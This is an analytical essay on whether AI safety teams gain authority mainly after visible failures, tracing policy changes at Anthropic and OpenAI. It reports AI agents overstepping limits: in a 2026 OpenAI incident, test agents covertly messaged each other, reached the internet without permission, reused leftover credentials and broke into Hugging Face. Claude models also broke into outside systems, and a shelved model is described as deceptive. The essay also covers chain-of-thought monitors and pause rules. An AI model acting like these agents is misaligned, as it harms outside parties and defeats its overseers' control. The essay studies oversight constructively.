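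Anthropic used its policy to require stronger safeguards for the first time in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing ASL-3 protections when its latest model didn't need them, because it expected that a later one might. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections in place and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, weaker standard.

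Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for weapons. It called the move "precautionary and provisional" in a statement quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The new protections included filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes another, a limit on outgoing data. A large model's files are enormous, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is more likely to get caught.

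This is a clear case of a company using a safety power without a prior failure, since nobody was known to have made a biological weapon with an AI model. But the company gave up little, because the protections didn't stop the release and few ordinary customers ask about biological weapons. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet by removing its policy's requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model.

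Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as having High ability in biology, though it had no definitive evidence of this.

In February 2026 OpenAI rated a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework also required it to protect against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also work for long periods without human direction. The Midas Project's reading seems at least as natural as OpenAI's, but no one outside the company had the power to settle the question.

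### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It argued that if it paused while its rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It kept the ASL-3 protections but turned the stronger measures it had planned for more capable models into recommendations for the whole industry.

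In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, write that they were unhappy about the policy change at first but came to see it more positively. They note that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. They also think a company should be honest about what it will do instead of leaving in place a promise it would break. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

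The old thresholds had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because it would then need expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, which was one of the thresholds. The new policy removed that threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had still published its promised report on the risks of sabotage by that model, so it wasn't simply avoiding the subject.

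The board's role also changed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, then share it with the board and the trust. Previously, both bodies heard about each important decision in advance. They must now approve a report themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals are creating anyway. Anthropic (2026) reports that in April the trust gained the right to request an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

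Management has fewer promises to keep, while people outside management have slightly more power to check what it does. This may be better than a promise nobody could enforce, but only if the trust is willing to use its new rights against the company's commercial interests.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. This was the company's most restrictive release decision. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

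Anthropic's policy didn't require this decision. The version in force that month had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic had clarified on 2 April that it remained free to pause or take other precautions even when the policy didn't require them. Its leaders therefore made the decision at their own discretion, and other leaders could have decided differently.

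The April restriction also came partly after a failure. In November 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. So the company already knew that people would use its models for hacking when it acted in April to limit a more dangerous form of that misuse.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what its Mythos model could do, as critics had suspected OpenAI of exaggerating in 2019. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better at finding them in practice. The danger was therefore real, though Anthropic also got a lot of publicity from describing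 it.

The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months is short, but a longer delay would have cost Anthropic more and helped less if rivals were about to catch up.

### The teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after creating it, as the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups to help meet its safety goals.

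The dispute over computing power was partly about what the promised 20% meant, because OpenAI had spread it over four years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise. The team might have expected 20 units straight away, or 5 units a year for four years. If the company's total then grew to 300 units within a year, 5 units would be less than 2% of the total. Executives could therefore have thought they were keeping the promise even though the researchers thought they had broken it.

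But this can't explain everything, because a team with an undisputed budget wouldn't have needed to keep asking for chips.

Others with similar concerns were also leaving. According to Nolan, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told *Fortune* in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Some of them moved to Anthropic, so safety work elsewhere benefited from some of the departures.

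Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. The team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. OpenAI moved the team's members to other departments. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready, and that he was leaving partly because of restrictions on what he could publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do independent research.

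In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. The team had six or seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and made Achiam chief futurist. The loss was much smaller than that of the Superalignment team, since Mission Alignment had no known power over products and Achiam didn't leave in protest.

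OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in nine months. In July 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role with real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. A spokesperson said OpenAI had consolidated decisions about these risks under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the technical work across several teams.

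OpenAI explained most of these changes by arguing that safety work does better inside the main research groups than in a separate team. Microsoft had defended breaking up its security group with a similar argument. The argument has some merit, but the people who left OpenAI mostly complained about resources and freedom to speak, and moving their colleagues to new managers didn't solve either problem.

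The Safety Advisory Group kept its formal role through all these changes up to June 2026. A written procedure may be easier to keep than a team because it costs less and the company has to publish a new version to remove it.

### Changes after users came to harm

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. In some published conversations it encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

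Before the launch, some of OpenAI's own testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. The company released the update anyway because the standard test results were good and users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. An employee had just boasted online that this was the fastest update yet to the company's main model.

On 2 May OpenAI published a review admitting that it had made the wrong decision. It said that it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. The staff in the interview studies had lacked such a rule. The rule applies to more than one product, but outsiders can't easily check how often OpenAI has used it.

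The protections for teenagers came after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, saying that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody had stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

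On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. On 29 September it introduced parental controls that let parents limit how their children used ChatGPT and alerted them to signs of serious distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to apply stricter rules to those who seemed to be under 18.

The parental controls came so soon after the lawsuit that it almost certainly sped them up, but it wasn't the only cause. About three weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI had announced reminders to take breaks and plans to consult mental health experts. By then newspapers had reported on several people whose delusions seemed to grow worse as they talked to ChatGPT.

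A rival's failure had much less effect on OpenAI. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. OpenAI didn't introduce parental controls until eleven months later, after it was sued too. Character.AI took about thirteen months from the lawsuit to stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

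OpenAI's safety staff gained little visible authority from the protections for teenagers. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, the company appointed a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing but kept responsibility for its own decisions. On the same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions for adults because it had reduced the serious mental health risks.

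### How fast and how far the changes went

| Change | What came before it | How fast | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 protections, 2025 | No known failure of this kind | 20 months from first policy to first use | Added safeguards, but the release went ahead |
| Limits on Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hackers' misuse of earlier models | Before any public release | Kept the model from the public for about two months |
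| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Public complaints | Three days | Withdrew the update and let staff's judgement block later launches |
| Protections for teenagers, 2025–26 | A death and a lawsuit | 34 days to parental controls, about five months to age checks | Changed the product and added advisers without a veto |

OpenAI moved much faster after public failures than Anthropic did under its policy, but the comparison is a little unfair. Anthropic had to invent a standard and build the safeguards to meet it, whereas OpenAI could return to the previous version of GPT-4o. OpenAI also had warnings before the public did. It introduced parental controls more than five months after Adam Raine's death, a longer delay than if counted from the lawsuit, and its system had been flagging his messages before he died.

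The changes made after failures also dealt narrowly with the harm that had prompted them. Parental controls help with teenagers in distress but do nothing about biological weapons, which Anthropic and OpenAI had prepared for without waiting for an attack. These preparations, however, demanded less of the companies than stopping a major product would have. The companies failed to keep or withdrew the more demanding commitments they had made in advance, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment and Anthropic's promise to pause.

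## AI companies after their models broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused some of its training, monitored much more of its research and cancelled a planned release. It also fired three safety researchers. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests, so it is possible to compare how four companies reacted to similar failures.

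### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the tests before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found that agents had reached the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a security tool flagged one of the hacking tests. The on-call staff worked out that the agents were messaging one another, but advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident and began fixing the weaknesses it found. The tests resumed two days later, and on 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

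Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. According to the report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know in early July that the agents had set up a way to communicate, or why this mattered. More than a week earlier, staff below them had worked out that the agents had done this. So the people who knew either couldn't stop the test or didn't think they should.

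The June decision looks like how people responded to near misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, since no obvious harm had occurred and the work continued. But an alert from a hacking test is hard to interpret, because the test is meant to produce alarming activity.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that would probably have helped. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misbehaviour. Before July, OpenAI ran them on many of its largest training runs and on most of the programming that agents did inside the company, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

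OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Some commentators concluded that the company had underestimated its own models, but its explanation implies that it misjudged the risk of its tests, not necessarily the ability of this particular model. Uber had made a similar mistake with the videos of its test operators.

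### What OpenAI changed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own models until 20 July, and told the public the next day. Changes made before 21 July therefore can't be responses to public knowledge of OpenAI's role.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Before or after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| June | Tightened controls as its models neared the top biology threshold | Before |
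| Reported 11 July | Lost its head of safety and moved safety teams under research | Before |
| July | Reportedly broke up the Preparedness team, which it denies | Unclear |
| Announced 20 July | Paused access to an internal model built for long tasks | Before |
| 20–25 July | Blocked the hacking test and shut down the model behind the break-in | Began the day before |
| 7 August | Slowed work on Astra, its next major model | After |
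| Announced 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and widened monitoring | After |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra | After |
| 9 October | Announced that it had fired three safety researchers | After |
| 18 November | Published a new account of its safeguards | After |

OpenAI decided to merge safety with research before it knew that the agents had got into Hugging Face. On the day of the intrusion, Stan reported that the head of safety was leaving and that the safety teams would move under a vice president of research and safety. The merger can't easily explain the missed warnings, because staff had already let the tests continue in June.

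There is a reasonable case for the merger. The failure happened in OpenAI's research environment, not in a product, and OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to it. Safety staff may be more likely to notice such rewards if they work alongside the people who design the training. But an executive who runs both research and safety has to decide whether to delay their own projects over safety concerns. Stamos had described a different problem at Facebook, where safety staff were too far from product leaders to influence them. OpenAI's arrangement brings safety staff closer to the people they need to influence, but may leave them less independent.

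The reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies, is harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* dated it to July, but the month alone doesn't show whether it came before or after the breach became public. OpenAI was still assessing catastrophic risks in August, when it judged that Astra might have crossed its highest threshold for hacking. But that doesn't show whether the same team was doing the work, or whether the people doing it had the same access to leaders.

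Two of the earlier changes count against the claim that safety functions gain authority mainly after visible failures. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in June as its models approached the top biology threshold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built to work on long tasks within the company, after testing showed kinds of failure that its usual pre-release checks had missed. It then used those failures to design new checks. The post appeared on 20 July, a day before OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

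OpenAI was responding to something like a near miss, and it seems to have handled it well. That same summer, it let a different persistent model continue its tests after three warnings. Its staff could clearly stop a model before any public harm, but whether they did depended on which team noticed the problem and what that team thought it meant.

### The training pause

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the hacking test across its research systems. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said it was accepting slower research in return for stricter controls, and its board's safety committee was overseeing the review.

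People outside OpenAI wanted to know more about the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions about it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

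OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after its first disclosure, and the report was fairly frank about the missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day. By comparison, Microsoft took about six months to correct one inaccurate post about Storm-0558. But OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful about the facts, because that week Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

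On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April, but that limited who could use an existing model.

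Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI ran smaller training runs to check its safeguards before starting its largest planned one, which was still on hold on 26 August. Work on products continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

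OpenAI's pause was short, but it interrupted work that an AI company is especially reluctant to delay. Its rivals could keep training, and no contract or regulator forced it to stop. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). It didn't say how many people moved or for how long, so the shift may have been temporary, like Zoom's 90-day freeze.

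### What the new monitoring costs

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It added a stricter rule for Astra that covers all of the model's tool use.

The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not to OpenAI's total computing. As an example with invented numbers, if the company uses 1,000 units of computing power a day and 300 of them run models that need monitoring, the monitors would use another 60 units, or 6% of the original total. OpenAI says the increase varies a lot between kinds of work.

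This is still a substantial sum for a company short of computing power, and it recurs every day. After the breach, OpenAI made monitoring a condition of doing the research, so a research team that wants to run a powerful model with tools must also pay for the monitoring. This gives safety work a steadier claim on resources than Superalignment had with its promised share of computing power.

OpenAI could have monitored its riskiest tests first, at a small fraction of the cost of full monitoring, so high cost alone doesn't explain why it waited. According to Forlini, experts told *Fortune* that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The breach also delayed research and harmed Hugging Face. Monitoring a few hacking tests would almost certainly have cost less, though OpenAI didn't know beforehand which tests would go wrong.

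### Who can stop a run

OpenAI also set a rule for what happens after an alert. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under OpenAI's new rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue the test, whereas they had, in effect, looked for a reason to stop it and found none. Anthropic's policy for new models had also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. OpenAI's rule is more demanding in one respect, because staff apply it to work already in progress, when stopping wastes computing power and annoys colleagues.

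The rule doesn't give safety staff a veto of their own. Researchers help decide whether an alert is false, and the experiment that would stop may be their own. In August OpenAI was still working out who could restart a run after a pause. That power may prove more important than the power to pause, because if a research executive can restart the run an hour later, safety staff have gained a way to interrupt work but little control over it.

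OpenAI wants software to eventually stop the most dangerous runs without waiting for a person to decide. That would have helped in June, when people saw the problem but let the test continue. It would also move some authority from safety staff to whoever sets the software's limits.

### Whether the breach caused the changes

OpenAI has given different accounts of why it made these changes. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening them in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's abilities. In the first statement, OpenAI may have meant only that the breach was not the sole reason.

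Astra gave OpenAI a separate reason to act. The Preparedness Framework had long required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model with "Critical" hacking ability. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. If that decision alone had led to the changes, they would be a good example of a capability threshold working as intended, before the model had harmed anyone.

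But some of the changes came too early to be explained by OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI suspended the tests and shut down the research model in July. On 21 July, more than two weeks before it reached that conclusion, it wrote in its first public statement about the breach that the incident showed a need for better monitoring during internal testing. The two-week training pause probably also began before the conclusion. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, and if it had ended by then, it must have started by 4 August. OpenAI might have had early signs of Astra's abilities by then, but it hadn't yet decided that they called for special treatment.

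Astra's threshold can explain why OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra with tools, but not the general monitoring requirement, which covers models no more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model behind most of the break-in was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had never intended to release it. A framework mainly for deciding whether a model was safe to release gave staff little reason to watch a research prototype closely.

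The breach had less effect in other areas. OpenAI says that it was developing many of its methods for training models to behave better well before July, and that the incident led it to use them more widely. The framework was also due for review. The safety teams probably already had plans for much of this work, as Microsoft's had in 2002, and the breach persuaded executives to accept the cost and delay.

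The two causes may be partly connected. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, safety experts took the breach as evidence that its models had reached the critical level for hacking, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI says that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but on 19 July another model from the same family used credentials left behind by earlier agents to regain control of one of OpenAI's internal services. Before the breach, OpenAI might have judged similar test results for Astra less serious.

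The breach almost certainly caused the first suspensions and the wider monitoring of ordinary research models, and it probably caused the two-week pause. The threshold explains the extra controls on Astra better than the breach does. Without the breach, OpenAI would probably still have slowed Astra in August, but it is much less clear whether the company would have paused training on other models.

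### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, at most five weeks after saying it would slow the model's development. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra used so much of OpenAI's computing power that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. At about the same time, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to agree on a voluntary pause with its rivals.

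Five weeks may have been enough to build the safeguards that Astra needed. When OpenAI announced the slowdown, it said it had already stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, and it moved safety work into the new secure environments first. But demand was heavy, so executives also had something to lose by waiting longer, and outsiders can't easily tell how much that influenced the date.

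OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that its release gate had become harder to pass. The company had planned to release the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped the plan because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

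Nobody outside OpenAI was known to have suffered harm from GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a planned release of its main product because of test results, before this model had caused a failure. In 2025 Anthropic had added its ASL-3 protections to a model but still released it. In April of that year OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update although the model's behaviour felt wrong to some testers.

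Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after a much more public failure in July, and the model's trouble staying within permitted tasks was similar to what went wrong then. If GPT-6.1 Astra had broken into another company in October, OpenAI would have found it very hard to explain why it had released the model after poor test results. OpenAI was therefore preventing a second failure of the same general kind, which it had much more reason to fear after the first.

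It also isn't known who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and they may have agreed with the safety staff from the start. A better test of the safety staff's authority would be a case in which they wanted to stop a release and the executives didn't. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

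On the day news of the cancelled release broke, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They say companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. They call full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into regular practice.

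If OpenAI fully adopts safety cases, its safety staff will take part in decisions that companies used to leave to researchers. Their authority would still depend on who judges the safety cases. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and a board agrees on the targets in advance. If a research team wrote and approved its own safety case, it would have more paperwork, but the same managers would remain in charge.

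By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, only Astra had such complete coverage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In it, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The rules were still expanding four months after the breach, although at Microsoft and Facebook the worst losses of authority came much later than that.

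### The October dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. According to Chan, OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

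Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company has good reasons to control what information leaves the company, especially after a breach that exposed its passwords and weaknesses. A researcher can have permission to talk to an outside evaluator and still share something the permission doesn't cover. But a company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The same possibility arose when Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021 for moving confidential files.

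The dismissals show that OpenAI's safety staff can lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator, and that the staff and the company can disagree about the limits on such contact. They aren't proof that OpenAI punishes dissent. It would help to know whether OpenAI had disciplined other employees for similar conduct, and whether METR thought the exchange was within the terms of its work.

The dispute is more serious because the evaluator is METR, one of the two outside groups that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such investigations depend on employees who know what to look for and can tell the investigators. If OpenAI's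 staff become more cautious about talking to METR, outsiders could learn less even with plenty of formal access.

### Stricter rules and disputed independence

The changes at OpenAI look quite different from one marker to the next.

| Marker | OpenAI from July to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Probably weaker: safety moved under an executive who also runs research |
| Resources | Stronger: staff moved to safety work, and monitoring received more computing power |
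| Right to stop a product | Stronger: staff should pause a run after a serious alert, and OpenAI shelved a model |
| Information and dissent | Mixed: staff can see more of what models do, but the dismissals may discourage some from speaking |
| Persistence | Too early to score, though monitoring was still expanding in November |

Safety teams have gained authority mostly through new procedures, while the losses and disputes concern the people who carry those procedures out. Something similar happened at Facebook after 2016, but OpenAI's new procedures are stronger than Facebook's were because they can interrupt the company's most important work.

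Employees may need less independence to enforce strict procedures than vague ones. If monitors page three teams and the rule requires a pause within 30 minutes, a nervous employee can cite the rule instead of arguing with a senior researcher. Gates's 2002 memo gave Microsoft's response team something similar to cite.

However, rules work best for dangers somebody has already thought of. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, but in early July the leaders handling the incident still didn't know the board existed. If the next serious problem falls outside the monitors' categories, OpenAI will depend on someone willing to raise it and a manager willing to listen. The merger and the dismissals make it harder to be confident that this will happen, even if each had a reasonable explanation.

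OpenAI's formal governance changed much less. In late August the Safety Advisory Group still advised the company's leaders, and the board's safety committee still provided oversight. The incident gave the committee more to review, but OpenAI announced neither a new right for the committee to approve large training runs nor a reporting line for safety staff that bypassed the head of research.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

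Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

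Anthropic judged that the models were at fault as well as the faulty setup, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. UK government testers separately reported another incident.

Anthropic didn't announce a pause like OpenAI's. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. It had already disclosed at least one break-in, and three weeks later it reported that the models' behaviour in all four cases was misaligned. Anthropic may have meant that its guardrails worked in normal use, without the unusual conditions testers had created. But OpenAI's models had also escaped during tests with reduced safeguards, so the distinction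 doesn't fully explain why only OpenAI paused.

Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covered Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) described the first publicly known case at Google in September. These disclosures, like Anthropic's, came after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the other companies to check their records or made it easier for them to admit what they had found.

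There is no documented organisational change at Anthropic, Google or Meta after these incidents, such as a new reporting line for safety staff, an increase in their numbers or a new right to stop a test. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a company can give its security staff control over hacking tests without announcing it. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised a detailed public report, which lawyers, customers and other AI companies were waiting to read.

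On the public record, four companies had broadly similar failures within a few months, and only OpenAI is known to have paused training afterwards. The most obvious difference is that OpenAI's failure did more visible damage. Its agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied private software, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI was also close to its hacking threshold with Astra. The public record doesn't show whether the damage or the threshold explains the pause, and the other three companies may have reacted less visibly.

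The comparison also lacks a similar AI company that had no such failure. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Since nearly every leading company has had an incident, whether a company had a failure matters less than how much the public knows about it and who investigated. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study its models' behaviour only after the break-in, and it controlled what they could see.

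## What the pattern implies when the first failure could be irreversible

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had months to tighten its rules, because the damage was limited. A company whose model helped someone start an epidemic might not get that chance. The worry rests on three premises:

1. Safety teams gain the power to stop dangerous work mainly after visible failures.
2. Some AI failures could be irreversible.
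3. Smaller failures may not come first, or companies may not heed them.

If all three hold, a safety team may get the power to prevent a catastrophe only after it has happened.

Safety teams sometimes gain authority before a failure. Waymo set up a board that could block releases before any serious crash of its own, and Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without waiting for an attack. But the argument depends only on powers that are expensive for a company to grant, such as stopping a large training run, and at AI companies those have mostly come late. Even Sam Altman, who had known the arguments about AI risk for years, said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" (quoted by Scott Alexander in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

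### Which failures nobody could undo

If thieves copy a model's files, the company can't recall the copies. An engineered virus would keep spreading after people understood the mistake, and an AI system that had escaped its developers' control might do the same. Size alone doesn't make a disaster irreversible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but airlines have learned from crashes that killed far more than 50 people.

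Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the most extreme view of the danger. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can test their methods only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on the same methods for a system that could. In their view, even a company that learned from every small failure could have learned the wrong lessons.

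In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that this leaves time to notice and correct harms. They would rather make society resilient to many possible failures than build policy around preventing a single decisive one.

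Slow adoption helps with an AI system that gives bad medical advice, because hospitals can try it on a few patients first. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, since the model behind most of that break-in was a research prototype that no customer had used. But the harm there was repairable, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They disagree with Yudkowsky mostly about what much more capable systems will do, and the failures so far can't settle that.

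### The chance of a warning in time

Suppose that warnings, meaning failures serious enough to make a company act, arrive at random at an average rate of *w* a year. Catastrophes arrive at a rate of *c* a year, and the company needs *T* years after a warning to put safeguards in place. If warnings and catastrophes are independent, the chance that a warning comes in time is

*w* / (*w* + *c*) × e^(−*cT*)

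The fraction is the chance that a warning comes before a catastrophe. The other term is the chance that no catastrophe happens during the *T* years the response takes.

If warnings come every two years on average (*w* = 0.5), catastrophes come every twenty (*c* = 0.05), and a response takes two years, the chance that a warning comes first and the company finishes responding before a catastrophe is 0.909 × 0.905, or about 82%. If warnings are as rare as catastrophes (*w* = 0.05), the chance falls to about 45%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

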